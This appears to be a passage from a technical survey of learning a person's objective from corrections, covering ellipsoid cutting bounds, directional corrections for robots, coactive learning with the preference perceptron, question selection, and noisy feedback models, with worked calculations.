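4. If it falls short by more than $\epsilon$, she demonstrates the best option. The learner cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, keeps the half that agrees with her, and draws the smallest ellipsoid around it.

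Let $x$ be a proposal that she corrects, $y$ the option she shows, and $v = y - x$. The correction and the learner's own choice give two inequalities:

$$(w^* + R) \cdot v > \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad (c + R) \cdot v \le 0.$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels $R$ and leaves $(w^* - c) \cdot v > \epsilon$. The learner keeps every $w$ with $(w - c) \cdot v \ge 0$, so it always keeps the true weights $w^*$.

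The cut also keeps every point near $w^*$. If the learner removes a point $w$, then $(w - c) \cdot v < 0$, and therefore $(w^* - w) \cdot v > \epsilon$. Amin and colleagues scale the option vectors so that the absolute values of each vector's entries sum to at most 1. The absolute values of the entries in $v$ then sum to at most 2, so $w$ must differ from $w^*$ by more than $\epsilon/2$ in at least one weight. A small box around $w^*$ therefore remains after every cut. Even if $w^*$ is in a corner of the original box, the remaining part has room for a ball of radius $\epsilon/4$.

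The rest is arithmetic. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius $\sqrt{d}$, no later one can be smaller than a ball of radius $\epsilon/4$, and each mistake multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. After $M$ mistakes,

$$\frac{M}{2(d+1)} \le d \ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}.$$

The limit therefore grows in proportion to $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$. With a tolerance of 0.1, it is 48 corrections for two weights and 1,064 for ten. The argument fails without the tolerance, because the true weights could then lie right next to a cut and the volume could shrink forever.

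Amin and colleagues state their theorem for a person who demonstrates the best option, but their proof works for any replacement that is better than the proposal by more than $\epsilon$. With an arbitrary list of candidates, a person who corrected in small steps could make the learner err almost once per candidate. That can't happen here, because a plane through the centre always removes a fixed share of the ellipsoid. If each replacement improves on the proposal by at least a tenth of $\epsilon$, the limit for ten weights rises from 1,064 to 1,571, but if the improvements can be arbitrarily small, the limit disappears.

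The learner needs more corrections when outcomes are partly random, because one run of the task is only a sample of what a good policy would achieve. Amin and colleagues have the person take over from the exact state in which the machine went wrong, since a fresh run from the start might never reach it. The learner averages a batch of these runs before each cut, so the limit also grows with $1/\epsilon^2$.

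Amin and colleagues prove that in the worst case every learner, however clever, makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. In their proof, each task depends only on whether a single weight is above or below some threshold. An adversary puts the threshold in the middle of the weight's remaining range, so the learner can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time. One pass through all the weights causes about $d/2$ mistakes and halves every range, and about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ passes are possible before the ranges are too small to matter.

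That leaves a gap of roughly a factor of $d$ between the proven limit and the unavoidable cost. The gap comes from the enclosing ellipsoid, as an original calculation shows. The surviving ball of radius $\epsilon/4$ doesn't depend on which centre the learner uses. If it acts on the centre of the largest ellipsoid inside the region, Khachiyan's inequality gives

$$0.844^M \ge \left(\frac{\epsilon}{4}\right)^d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le 5.9\, d \ln\frac{4}{\epsilon}.$$

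The centroid gives the same formula with about 2.2 in place of 5.9. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the limits are about 218 corrections with the inner ellipsoid and 80 with the centroid, compared with 1,064 with the enclosing ellipsoid. The limits for the inner ellipsoid and the centroid grow in proportion to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, so no learner can guarantee a limit that is lower by more than a constant factor.

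### Few mistakes without knowing the objective

Here too, a learner can stop making mistakes long before it has learned what the person wants. The travel assistant's two corrections left a strip between parallel lines. If the user only travels on this route, and only the prices change, every further correction adds another parallel line, which makes the strip narrower but no shorter. The assistant learns how she values three extra hours against 180 kg of carbon dioxide, so it can book this route perfectly, but it never learns what an hour is worth to her. If she then travels somewhere with a slow cheap train and a fast expensive one, it may book the wrong one.

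Amin and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which the same task keeps coming up and the learner can copy the person's first demonstration forever without being corrected again. They call finding the weights *identification* and doing well on new tasks *generalization*, and their mistake bound covers only generalization. A late mistake is always possible, so the person has to keep watching until the learner has identified the weights.

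A learner doesn't need to know whether the same amount has been added to the reward of every state, because this never changes which policy is best. Amin and colleagues prove that if rewards are attached to states, this is the only difference between reward functions that no task can reveal. They also prove that once no possible task could expose a mistake by the learner, its weights are within $\epsilon$ of the true ones. But when someone else chooses the tasks, the learner can't ensure that it reaches this point.

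If all the options are alike in some respect, the learner also can't tell how much the person cares about it, so Amin and colleagues measure how much the options vary in the direction in which they vary least. If the environment is fixed but the task rewards can vary, a suitable sequence of rewards lets the learner locate the weights, with a larger error when this minimum variation is smaller.

A simulation in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between identifying the true weights and behaving well. The task was to swing up a pendulum, with four unknown weights. Jin and colleagues tested an established method that uses the size of each correction as well as its direction, and they tried three sizes of correction. At two of the sizes, the method settled on the wrong weights. Jin and colleagues suggest that these weights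 produced the same motion and cost as the true ones, and their measurements of both support this.

### Using only the direction of a correction

Jin and colleagues object to using the size of a correction because people easily overshoot. As the robot gets closer to what the person wants, the range of pushes that improve its behavior shrinks.

Suppose a robot carries a cup over a table at a height of $u$ metres, chosen to minimise a cost with two terms. The first, $u^2$, penalises lifting the cup. The second, $w(1-u)^2$, penalises passing too close to a laptop, but the robot doesn't know the weight $w$. The total cost is lowest at $u = w/(1+w)$. The robot guesses that $w = 1$ and carries the cup at 0.5 metres. The user's true weight is 1.5, so she wants the cup at 0.6 metres. She pushes the arm up, but too far, to 0.9 metres.

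If the learner assumes that the new height is better than the old one, it concludes that

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 w < 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > 2.33.$$

This rules out her true weight. If the learner instead assumes only that *up* was the right direction, it uses the slope of the cost at 0.5 metres, which is $1 - w$. Moving up lowers the cost if the slope is negative, so the learner concludes that $w > 1$. This is correct, and the conclusion would be the same if she had pushed the arm up by a centimetre or by a metre.

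The same reasoning works for a robot with many joints and many weights. Let $u$ be the full list of commands in its plan and $J(u, w)$ the cost. Because the cost is a weighted sum plus known terms, so is its slope, which has the form $\nabla J(u, w) = Hw + k$. The robot can compute $H$ and $k$ from its plan and a model of its own motion. The person's correction $a$ changes a command at some moment, as when she turns a steering wheel. Jin and colleagues assume that $a$ points downhill on her true cost:

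$$a \cdot \nabla J(u, w^*) < 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (H^{\top}a) \cdot w^* + a \cdot k < 0.$$

This is one side of a plane. The robot chose its plan to minimise the cost under its current guess $c$, so the slope under $c$ is zero and the plane passes through $c$. Pushing twice as hard doubles both terms, so the plane doesn't move.

Half of all possible pushes satisfy the assumption, however close the robot is to the desired motion. But the correction has to be a change to the robot's commands, so if a person pushes the hand of a robot arm, the robot must first translate the push into forces at its joints.

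### Learning where the safe region ends

Xie and colleagues apply the same idea to safety limits. Their robot uses *model predictive control*. It plans a short way ahead with a model of its own motion, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from wherever it has ended up. The robot knows the cost $J$ of the task, but it doesn't know which plans the person considers safe. It treats a plan $\xi$ as safe if

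$$g_w(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + w \cdot \phi(\xi) \le 0.$$

To stay inside this limit, the robot minimises the cost of the task plus a penalty that grows without bound as the plan nears the edge of the safe region:

$$B(\xi, w) = J(\xi) - \gamma \ln\big(-g_w(\xi)\big).$$

The fixed number $\gamma$ sets how cautious the robot is. Xie and colleagues assume that a correction $a$ points downhill on $B$ under the person's true weights, and that she makes it while the plan is still safe, since there is little point in correcting a car that has already crashed. Written out, the first assumption is

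$$a \cdot \nabla J(\xi) + \frac{\gamma}{-g_{w^*}(\xi)}\, a \cdot \nabla g_{w^*}(\xi) \le 0.$$

The fraction grows as the plan approaches the edge, so a push near the edge counts as mostly about safety, while a push in open space may be about finishing the job faster.

With the weights in the denominator, this doesn't look like a plane. But $-g_{w^*}(\xi)$ is positive while the plan is safe, so multiplying through by it keeps the direction of the inequality:

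$$-g_{w^*}(\xi)\,\big(a \cdot \nabla J(\xi)\big) + \gamma\, a \cdot \nabla g_{w^*}(\xi) \le 0.$$

Both $g$ and its slope are weighted sums, so the left side is now linear in the weights and the correction cuts the space of weights with a plane. The plane again passes through the current guess, because the robot's plan minimises $B$ under that guess. Assuming the plan was still safe gives a second plane, which can remove more candidates.

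### How many directional corrections

Both groups of researchers have the robot act on the centre of the largest ellipsoid inside the region. They take from older work the claim that each correction then leaves at most $1 - 1/d$ of the region's volume. Xie and colleagues also assume that the person would be happy with a range of weights, wide enough to contain a ball of radius $\rho$, and that no correction contradicts any point in the ball. The region can then never become smaller than the ball. If $V_0$ is the region's starting volume and $\tau_d$ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the robot should find acceptable weights within

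$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(\tau_d\,\rho^d / V_0\right)}{\ln(1 - 1/d)} \right\rceil$$

corrections, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose every weight starts between $-1$ and $1$, and the ball has a radius of 0.1. For two weights, the square has an area of 4 and the ball is a disc with an area of 0.0314, so $K = 7$. For ten weights, $K = 276$.

However, the figure of 7 relies on a false claim, that with two weights every cut removes at least half the area. A diagonal cut through the centre of the square leaves a triangle, and a second cut through the triangle's centre, parallel to one side, can leave 5/9 of it. One cut like this invalidates the argument, because even seven exact halvings only just bring the area (0.0313) below that of the disc.

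Khachiyan's inequality guarantees a limit of about $13.6\,d$ corrections, because the largest ellipsoid inside the starting box is a ball of radius 1 and its volume can't shrink below that of a ball of radius 0.1. The limit is fewer than 28 corrections for two weights and about 136 for ten. The earlier figure of 276 is therefore safe but too pessimistic, while the earlier 7 is too optimistic to count as a guarantee.

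Jin and colleagues use a different stopping point, which gives 7 and 219 for the same box. They stop when the region's volume is no larger than that of a cube with sides of $2\epsilon$, and treat $\epsilon$ as indicating how far the guess may be from the truth. But a region with a small volume can still be long. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two weights, the learner may stop with a strip 2 units long and 0.02 wide, and its guess could be off by almost 1 in one of the weights.

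In simulations, the learners needed fewer corrections than the formula allows. Xie and colleagues compared central and random points in a two-weight task with a larger box and a smaller target. The average there was 11.76 corrections, below the formula's maximum of 16. (The paper gives the maximum as 17.28, but that figure leaves out the $\pi$ in the area of the disc.) In a simulated robot-arm task with five weights, 25 to 30 corrections were enough, compared with a maximum of 69. In both tasks, the simulated user knew the true limit and always pushed in a helpful direction.

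People won't always manage that, so both methods assume only that corrections point the right way *on average*. Jin and colleagues therefore have the robot average several corrections before it cuts. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues cuts after every correction, so one push in the wrong direction removes the true weights even if the pushes are right on average. If each push independently has a 10% chance of pointing the wrong way, the chance that 20 in a row are right is only about 12%. Their guarantee therefore requires every correction used for a cut to point the right way, which is a stronger assumption than the one they state.

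### Choosing what to ask

So far the learner has controlled only its own proposals. If it can also choose the tasks, it needs far fewer demonstrations. Amin and colleagues prove that it can then identify every weight to within $\epsilon$ from a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, however many weights there are.

Their learner does this by building artificial tasks in which each weight is the reward for being in a particular place. From each place, the person can either stay or move permanently to a reference place with zero reward. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to every place and watches what she does. The weight plus that bonus or penalty must be at least zero where she stays and at most zero where she leaves. One demonstration covers all the places, so it halves the possible range of every weight. Four demonstrations shrink the width of each range from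 2 to 0.125, so its midpoint is within 0.1 of the true weight.

The saving is smaller than the number of demonstrations suggests, because each demonstration contains a separate yes-or-no answer for each weight. With ten weights, the four demonstrations contain 40 answers, and the total number of answers still grows in proportion to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. The person also has to work through tasks designed only to test her, including many that the learner would have done well without help.

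Comparisons require less of her because the learner chooses the two options, and with them the plane along which her answer will cut. But Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that each comparison carries only a little information, so the learner has to choose its questions well. Bıyık develops two ways to do this. One is *volume removal*, in which the learner looks for the question whose answer will eliminate the most candidate weights. The other uses *mutual information*, which measures how much the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the weights.

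If people always answer correctly, the two criteria favour the same questions, because the best plane is simply the one that splits the region in half. They come apart when answers are noisy and the learner only lowers a candidate's probability instead of removing it. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates and two possible questions:

- The options in question A are identical, so under either candidate the person picks at random.
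- In question B, one candidate gives her a 90% chance of picking the left option, and the other gives her a 10% chance.

To measure volume removal, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of her answer under that candidate, then checks how much the total falls. For both questions it falls by exactly half, whatever she answers, so volume removal gives the learner no reason to prefer B. Mutual information scores A at zero and B at about 0.53 bits, because it subtracts the uncertainty about her answer that would remain even if the learner knew her weights, which for A is all of the uncertainty.

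A learner that picks questions by mutual information can still waste them if it starts out confident in false beliefs. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot that has already learned from demonstrations by someone who couldn't attend to everything. In one example, a user showing the robot how to carry a mug of coffee carefully avoids the laptop but gives little attention to how close the mug comes to her. The robot may conclude that she doesn't mind, and then has to use its first questions to correct that belief.

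Their remedy is to sort the features into those the user taught well, those she neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. The robot finds the neglected ones from statistical patterns in the demonstrations and uses a language model to pick out the irrelevant ones. It keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero, and starts afresh on the neglected ones. Nearly all its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing pairs of paths by mutual information favours pairs that differ in them. The robot also tells the user which features to look at when she answers.

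In simulations with a robot arm, this starting point beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the new starting point and the explanations each significantly improved how well the robot recovered the objective, and they worked better together. The approach depends on sorting the features correctly. If the robot classifies a feature the user cares about as irrelevant, it starts out nearly certain that the feature's weight is zero, and its questions will tend to avoid the feature it most needs to ask about.

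## Learning from small improvements without tracking the candidates

Cutting methods track every set of weights that is still possible, and a single wrong correction can make them discard the true one. In *coactive learning*, the learner keeps only its current guess at the weights and adjusts it after each correction. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proposed this for systems whose users improve a result without perfecting it. Suppose a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. She would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, but she may never have seen a better page further down.

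### How much a correction has to help

In round $t$, the learner proposes $x_t$, the person replaces it with $y_t$, and the best available option is $x_t^*$. Her objective is again a weighted sum of features, $r(x) = w^* \cdot \phi(x)$. The value lost in that round is $r(x_t^*) - r(x_t)$, and the average of these losses is the average *regret*:

$$\text{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(x_t^*) - r(x_t)\big).$$

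The learner never observes these values. It sees only the replacement, or no change if she leaves the proposal alone.

Someone who makes only tiny improvements can correct a learner almost endlessly, so a guarantee requires a minimum improvement per correction. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback *strictly $\alpha$-informative* if every correction closes at least a share $\alpha$ of the gap in value between the learner's proposal and the best option. If the proposal is worth 0.5, the best option is worth 0.9 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the replacement must be worth at least 0.7.

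People will sometimes fall short of this, so the general definition adds a *slack* term $\xi_t$. In the version from Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*,

$$r(y_t) - r(x_t) = \alpha\big(r(x_t^*) - r(x_t)\big) - \xi_t.$$

If the person in the example mistakenly picks something worth 0.2, the slack is $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$. A correction that recovers more than its share has negative slack, which offsets mistakes elsewhere. Any behaviour fits this equation with some slack, so the definition doesn't restrict how people behave until someone limits the total slack.

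### The preference perceptron

The simplest coactive learner is the *preference perceptron*, which also appears in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011). It works as follows:

1. Start with every weight at zero, so $w_1 = 0$.
2. In each round, propose the option with the highest score $w_t \cdot \phi(x)$.
3. When the person returns $y_t$, add the difference in features to the weights: $w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(y_t) - \phi(x_t)$.

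For example, a travel assistant scores trips from 0 to 1 on speed and cleanliness. It starts with no preference and happens to propose a flight (0.8, 0.1), which the user changes to a train (0.3, 0.9). The weights become $(-0.5, 0.8)$, so the assistant now treats speed as a drawback. Given two equally clean trains with speeds of 0.3 and 0.6, it proposes the slower one. The user picks the faster one, which raises the weight on speed to $-0.2$. The weight is still negative, so the assistant makes the same mistake again and needs a second correction. A learner that acted on a point inside the version space wouldn't repeat a mistake on the same pair of trains.

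The perceptron nevertheless has a guarantee, because its weights can't grow quickly in length, while every useful correction pushes them towards $w^*$. Let $R$ be the greatest length of any feature vector, and let $v_t = \phi(y_t) - \phi(x_t)$. After each round,

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + 2\,w_t \cdot v_t + \|v_t\|^2.$$

The middle term is at most zero, because the learner chose the option that scored highest under $w_t$. The last term is at most $(2R)^2$, because $v_t$ is the difference between two vectors of length at most $R$. The weights start at zero, so after $T$ rounds

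$$\|w_{T+1}\|^2 \le 4R^2T.$$

The final weights are the sum of all the updates. Multiplying them by the true weights therefore gives the total improvement from the person's corrections:

$$w^* \cdot w_{T+1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w^* \cdot v_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(y_t) - r(x_t)\big).$$

The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the total improvement is at most $2R\,\|w^*\|\sqrt{T}$. By the definition of slack, the total improvement also equals $\alpha$ times the total loss, minus the total slack. Hence

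$$\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(x_t^*) - r(x_t)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \le 2R\,\|w^*\|\sqrt{T},$$

and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives

$$\text{REG}_T \le \frac{2R\,\|w^*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t.$$

The learner doesn't need to know $\alpha$, which appears only in the analysis. If the person's choices are partly random, the same limit holds for the expected regret, with the expected slack in place of $\xi_t$.

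Suppose the feature vectors and the true weights have length at most 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there is no slack. The average regret is at most $4/\sqrt{T}$, so the learner needs 1,600 rounds to guarantee an average of at most 0.1 and 6,400 to guarantee 0.05. One mistake with a slack of 0.5 raises the bound after 1,600 rounds from 0.1 to only about 0.1006. If the person giving corrections makes such a mistake in every tenth round and nothing offsets it, the slack adds 0.1 to the bound no matter how many rounds there are.

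No learner can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with a problem that has as many features as rounds. In round $t$ there are two options, which score $+1$ and $-1$ on feature $t$ and zero on every other feature, so earlier rounds don't help the learner choose. An adversary waits for the learner's choice and makes the other option correct by setting that feature's true weight to $1/\sqrt{T}$ or $-1/\sqrt{T}$. The vector of $T$ weights has length 1, and the learner loses $2/\sqrt{T}$ in every round, which is exactly the perceptron's limit for $\alpha = 1$.

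### Regret compared with counting cuts

The lower bound requires a new feature in every round. With a fixed number of features $d$, some learners can guarantee much less regret than the perceptron over a long run. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) considers a navigation service that suggests a route and then observes which one the driver takes. It proves that if the driver always takes the best route, a cutting method can keep total regret over $T$ rounds proportional to $d\log T$. The perceptron's limit on total regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$.

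An ordinary mistake bound would not be enough to prove this, because with a tolerance of 0.1, a learner could lose just under 0.1 in every round without being corrected, a total of almost 100,000 over a million rounds. Gollapudi and colleagues point out that even after a cutting method has found a plane close to the true weights, later planes may be further away. Their learner therefore enlarges the region by $1/T$ in every direction before acting on its centroid.

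Their result depends on the service seeing the best route. In a variant, the service suggests several routes and the driver takes one at least as good as the best suggestion. Gollapudi and colleagues construct a case with two suggestions in which every learner's total regret can become exponential in $d$. The perceptron's guarantee avoids this problem only by assuming that each correction recovers a fixed share of the loss.

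Tracking the region is also slow. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimate that the computation per round in the method of Gollapudi and colleagues grows at least as fast as $T^3$. The method of Sakaue and colleagues has the same $d\log T$ limit on total regret but keeps only the current weights and a $d \times d$ matrix, so the computation per round doesn't grow with $T$. They also prove that no learner can guarantee total regret that grows more slowly than $d$.

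A version of this method tolerates poor choices by the person. If her choices fall short of the best ones by a total of $\Delta$, the regret grows by a term proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta\, d\log T}$. But Sakaue and colleagues measure this regret against what she chose, so a learner can have low regret while copying her mistakes.

The perceptron's limit has no term for the number of features, but it depends on the lengths of the vectors, which may grow with that number. In the setting of Amin and colleagues, each weight can be anywhere from $-1$ to 1, so a vector of $d$ weights can have length $\sqrt{d}$. With 100 weights, the 1,600 rounds can become 160,000. When only a few features matter, a variant from Shivaswamy and Joachims that multiplies the weights instead of adding to them may need far fewer rounds. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each between $-1$ and 1, and one feature has all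 the weight. For an average regret of 0.1 with $\alpha = 0.5$, the formulas give roughly 80,000 rounds for this variant and 1.6 million for the ordinary perceptron.

Which guarantee is more useful depends on how much work a correction takes. A search engine handles many queries, and a small study of clicks suggests it can often infer improvements without extra work from users, so limiting the total value lost makes sense. If someone has to stop a robot and push its arm, limiting the number of corrections is more useful. Neither the regret limit nor the mistake bound rules out a disaster. In the example with 1,600 rounds, an average regret of 0.1 still allows the greatest possible loss, 2, in 80 rounds.

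Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the perceptron with simulated users on search data from Yahoo and film ratings from MovieLens, and it learned faster than its worst-case limit would suggest. Regret usually fell substantially within tens or hundreds of rounds. When the simulated corrections came from actual relevance labels, which no weighted sum of the features fits perfectly, regret in the search task levelled off above zero. It was slightly higher when the simulated user looked through 25 results instead of 10, because a user searching a longer list for the highest label was more likely to pick a page whose label was misleading.

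Corrections also did much better than comparisons with random alternatives. On the search task, a learner that compared its current weights with a randomly altered version took about 28,000 rounds to match what the perceptron achieved in fewer than 100. The comparison learner didn't select its comparisons to be informative, so the result doesn't show that corrections beat well-chosen comparisons.

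### Experts who can make only small changes

Some problems are too hard for either the learner or the person to solve perfectly. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, use the example of planning a tour through many places. An expert can make the tour shorter by removing two links and reconnecting it, then look for another such change, but she can't be sure of finding the best tour. They count each change as one unit of effort and try to limit the total.

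They assume that each change improves the tour by at least $\kappa$, and that no single change would improve the learner's proposal under its own weights. Let $C_t$ be the number of changes in round $t$ and $M$ the number of proposals she changes. The perceptron proof then gives

$$\kappa\sum_t C_t \le 2R\,\|w^*\|\sqrt{M}.$$

Goetschalckx and colleagues conclude that the average effort falls at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$. They prove a faster rate, $1/T$, for a *cost-sensitive* perceptron, which multiplies each update by the number of changes the expert made. But the ordinary perceptron has the faster rate too, as a short original derivation shows. Every proposal she changes takes at least one change, so $M \le \sum_t C_t$, and therefore

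$$\sum_t C_t \le \frac{4R^2\|w^*\|^2}{\kappa^2}.$$

With vectors of length at most 1 and $\kappa = 0.1$, the expert makes at most 400 changes in total, however many tours she plans. The cost-sensitive version puts the same limit on the sum of the *squared* efforts, which is a stronger guarantee when some proposals need many changes.

Both limits assume that the learner still ranks its own proposal above the expert's final version. Otherwise, the learner uses an earlier version from her sequence of changes, and her later changes don't count towards the limit.

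The same argument bounds the number of mistakes a learner makes when a person corrects a proposal only if she can improve it by more than $\epsilon$. The table compares this bound with the bound for a learner that acts on the centre of the largest ellipsoid inside the region. Both columns are original calculations that apply when feature and weight vectors have length at most 1 and every correction is truthful.

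| Learner | Limit on corrections, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Limit on corrections, $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron, any number of weights | 400 | 40,000 |
| Inner ellipsoid, 10 weights | About 218 | About 353 |
| Inner ellipsoid, 1,000 weights | About 21,800 | About 35,300 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the perceptron's limit on corrections but adds only about four corrections per weight to the ellipsoid's limit. The perceptron is therefore better when there are many features, and the ellipsoid is better when there are few features and the answer must be precise.

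Goetschalckx and colleagues tested their methods with simulated experts on four kinds of problem. The cost-sensitive perceptron did best at planning paths and single tours. It did worst at planning tours for four salespeople when the learner could see all the relevant features, possibly because the large early corrections moved its weights too far. On a search-ranking task, capping the expert's changes at 5 to 15 per problem brought the cost-sensitive perceptron close to the ordinary perceptron, which did best. Methods that adjusted the weights just enough to fix the latest mistake generally did poorly, and noise made them worse.

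### Users who add missing features

All these guarantees assume that the learner knows which features matter. But someone planning a trip may replace Central Park with a museum and only then realise that she prefers to be indoors in winter. In *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017), the learner can ask why she made a change. Her answer becomes a new feature with a weight of zero, and the perceptron updates its weights as usual.

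Asking after every correction would be tiresome, so the learner asks only when the version space is empty, meaning that no set of weights on its current features would rank every replacement above the proposal it replaced. The learner must therefore store past corrections, and it can mistake a user's error for a missing feature. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy user could cause the learner to ask every time, though they didn't see this in their simulations.

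Their regret limit treats missing features much like mistakes. If $\eta_t$ is the part of a correction's improvement that comes from features the learner doesn't yet have, then

$$\text{REG}_T \le \frac{2R\,\|w^*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\xi_t + \eta_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an average $\eta_t$ of 0.05 adds 0.1 to the limit until the learner acquires the missing features.

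Teso and colleagues tested this with 20 simulated users on an artificial task with 50 features. A learner that started with two features reached a median loss of zero after 41 rounds, when it had acquired about 30. A learner that had all 50 from the start needed 11 rounds, and learners with a fixed 80% of the features never reached zero. On a trip-planning task, the method eventually did about as well as a learner with a fixed 60% of the features, while using about 20 features instead of about 75. Having the right features seems to have mattered more than having many. However, the simulated users could always name a feature that had contributed to the improvement, which real users may find harder.

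### Turning other feedback into losses

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) extends the preference perceptron and its regret limit to robot trajectories. The perceptron needs the person to provide an alternative it can compare with its own proposal, but a person might also tell a robot to "avoid doors" without showing it a better path. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) proposes a *meta-algorithm* (a general recipe for building learners) that can use either kind of feedback.

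The designer writes a rule that turns each piece of feedback into a loss for every action the robot could have taken. If a person demonstrates an action, that action gets a loss of 0 and every other action gets 100. If the person says "avoid doors", actions that stay further from doors than the robot's choice get 0 and the rest get 100. The robot then applies a standard online learning method to a convex upper bound on these losses.

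Schmittle and colleagues prove that the total regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}/\alpha$ under three main conditions. First, switching to the action that looks best under the constructed loss must recover at least a share $\alpha$ of the true loss. Second, the constructed loss must be steep enough that the robot's shortfall under it is at least as large as the true improvement from that switch. Third, some set of weights must fit nearly all the feedback, with a total loss that grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

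Coactive learning fits the meta-algorithm, but its natural constructed loss violates the last condition, so the general proof gives only a useless limit proportional to $T$. Schmittle and colleagues use the original perceptron proof instead to get $\sqrt{T}$. The method therefore extends to many kinds of feedback more easily than the guarantee does.

The method was tested on a simulated small racecar driving through three houses, with programs as teachers. Demonstrated actions consistently needed the fewest corrections. Neither comparisons nor instructions such as "avoid doors" consistently came second. With moderate noise in the feedback, the car still did its task well, but with twice as much noise, it followed the path and ignored the doors.

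The teacher's tolerance also mattered. In the house where the teacher wanted the car to avoid stairs and chairs, correcting every departure from her preferred action produced the behaviour she wanted but required more corrections. As her tolerance rose, she corrected the car less often, and it increasingly just followed the path without avoiding the stairs or chairs.

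## When a correction is wrong or no candidate is right

If a learner permanently drops every candidate that a reply contradicts, a single false reply removes the person's true objective. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of being false, the true objective survives 40 replies with probability $0.95^{40}$, or about 0.13. The learner may not detect the error, because it usually still has other candidates to act on.

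Xie and colleagues, whose robots learned safety limits from directional corrections, name wrong corrections as the main reason for failed trials in their studies with people. In one trial, a player steering a simulated drone gave a wrong "up" correction at the start and never got it back on course. The preference perceptron treats a mistake like this as slack. A cutting method needs some way to keep a candidate despite evidence against it.

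### Lowering a candidate's weight instead of removing it

The usual remedy is to treat mistakes as unlikely instead of impossible. The *Boltzmann model* of noisy choice assumes that a person with objective $r$ picks option $x$ with probability

$$P(x \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\beta r(x')}},$$

where the sum covers every option she could have picked. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable she is. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the best option almost every time. With only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which most systems that learn from comparisons use:

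$$P(y \text{ over } x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r(y) - r(x))}}.$$

After each reply, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of getting that reply if that candidate were right, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the travel assistant has two equally likely candidates. Under candidate A, the train is worth 20 euros more to the user than the flight, and under candidate B it is worth 10 euros less. With $\beta = 0.1$ per euro, the user changes the flight to the train with probability 0.88 under A and 0.27 under B. If she does, A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.77, whereas strict elimination would have removed B.

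Now suppose she faces the same choice again and picks the flight. Strict elimination leaves no candidates. The Boltzmann learner lowers A's probability to 0.35, so B becomes the most probable candidate. One of her two choices must have been a slip, and under the model a slip that costs her 10 euros is more likely than one that costs her 20.

### The price of noise

A truthful yes-or-no reply that splits the candidates evenly carries one bit of information. If the reply is wrong 10% of the time, the learner also has to allow for the possibility that it is false. The entropy $H$ measures this uncertainty:

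$$H = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47.$$

That leaves about 0.53 bits per reply, so 19 such replies give the learner about as much information as ten truthful ones. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates. The number of replies is a rough minimum, and the last column applies to a learner that strictly eliminates candidates.

| Share of false replies | Bits per reply | Replies for a million candidates | Chance that the true objective survives 20 strict cuts |
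|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 20 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.71 | 28 | 36% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 38 | 12% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 72 | 1% |
| 30% | 0.12 | 168 | 0.08% |
| 40% | 0.03 | 687 | 0.004% |

Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, prove that a learner can come close to this minimum. In their setting, the learner proposes a complete answer, such as a ranking, and the person either accepts it or points out a mistake. Each reply is true with probability $p$, and the false ones may be deliberately misleading. The learner works as follows:

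1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. Propose a central candidate, chosen so that any correction the person could make agrees with at most half of the total weight.
3. Multiply the weight of each candidate that agrees with her reply by $p$, and the weight of every other candidate by $1-p$.
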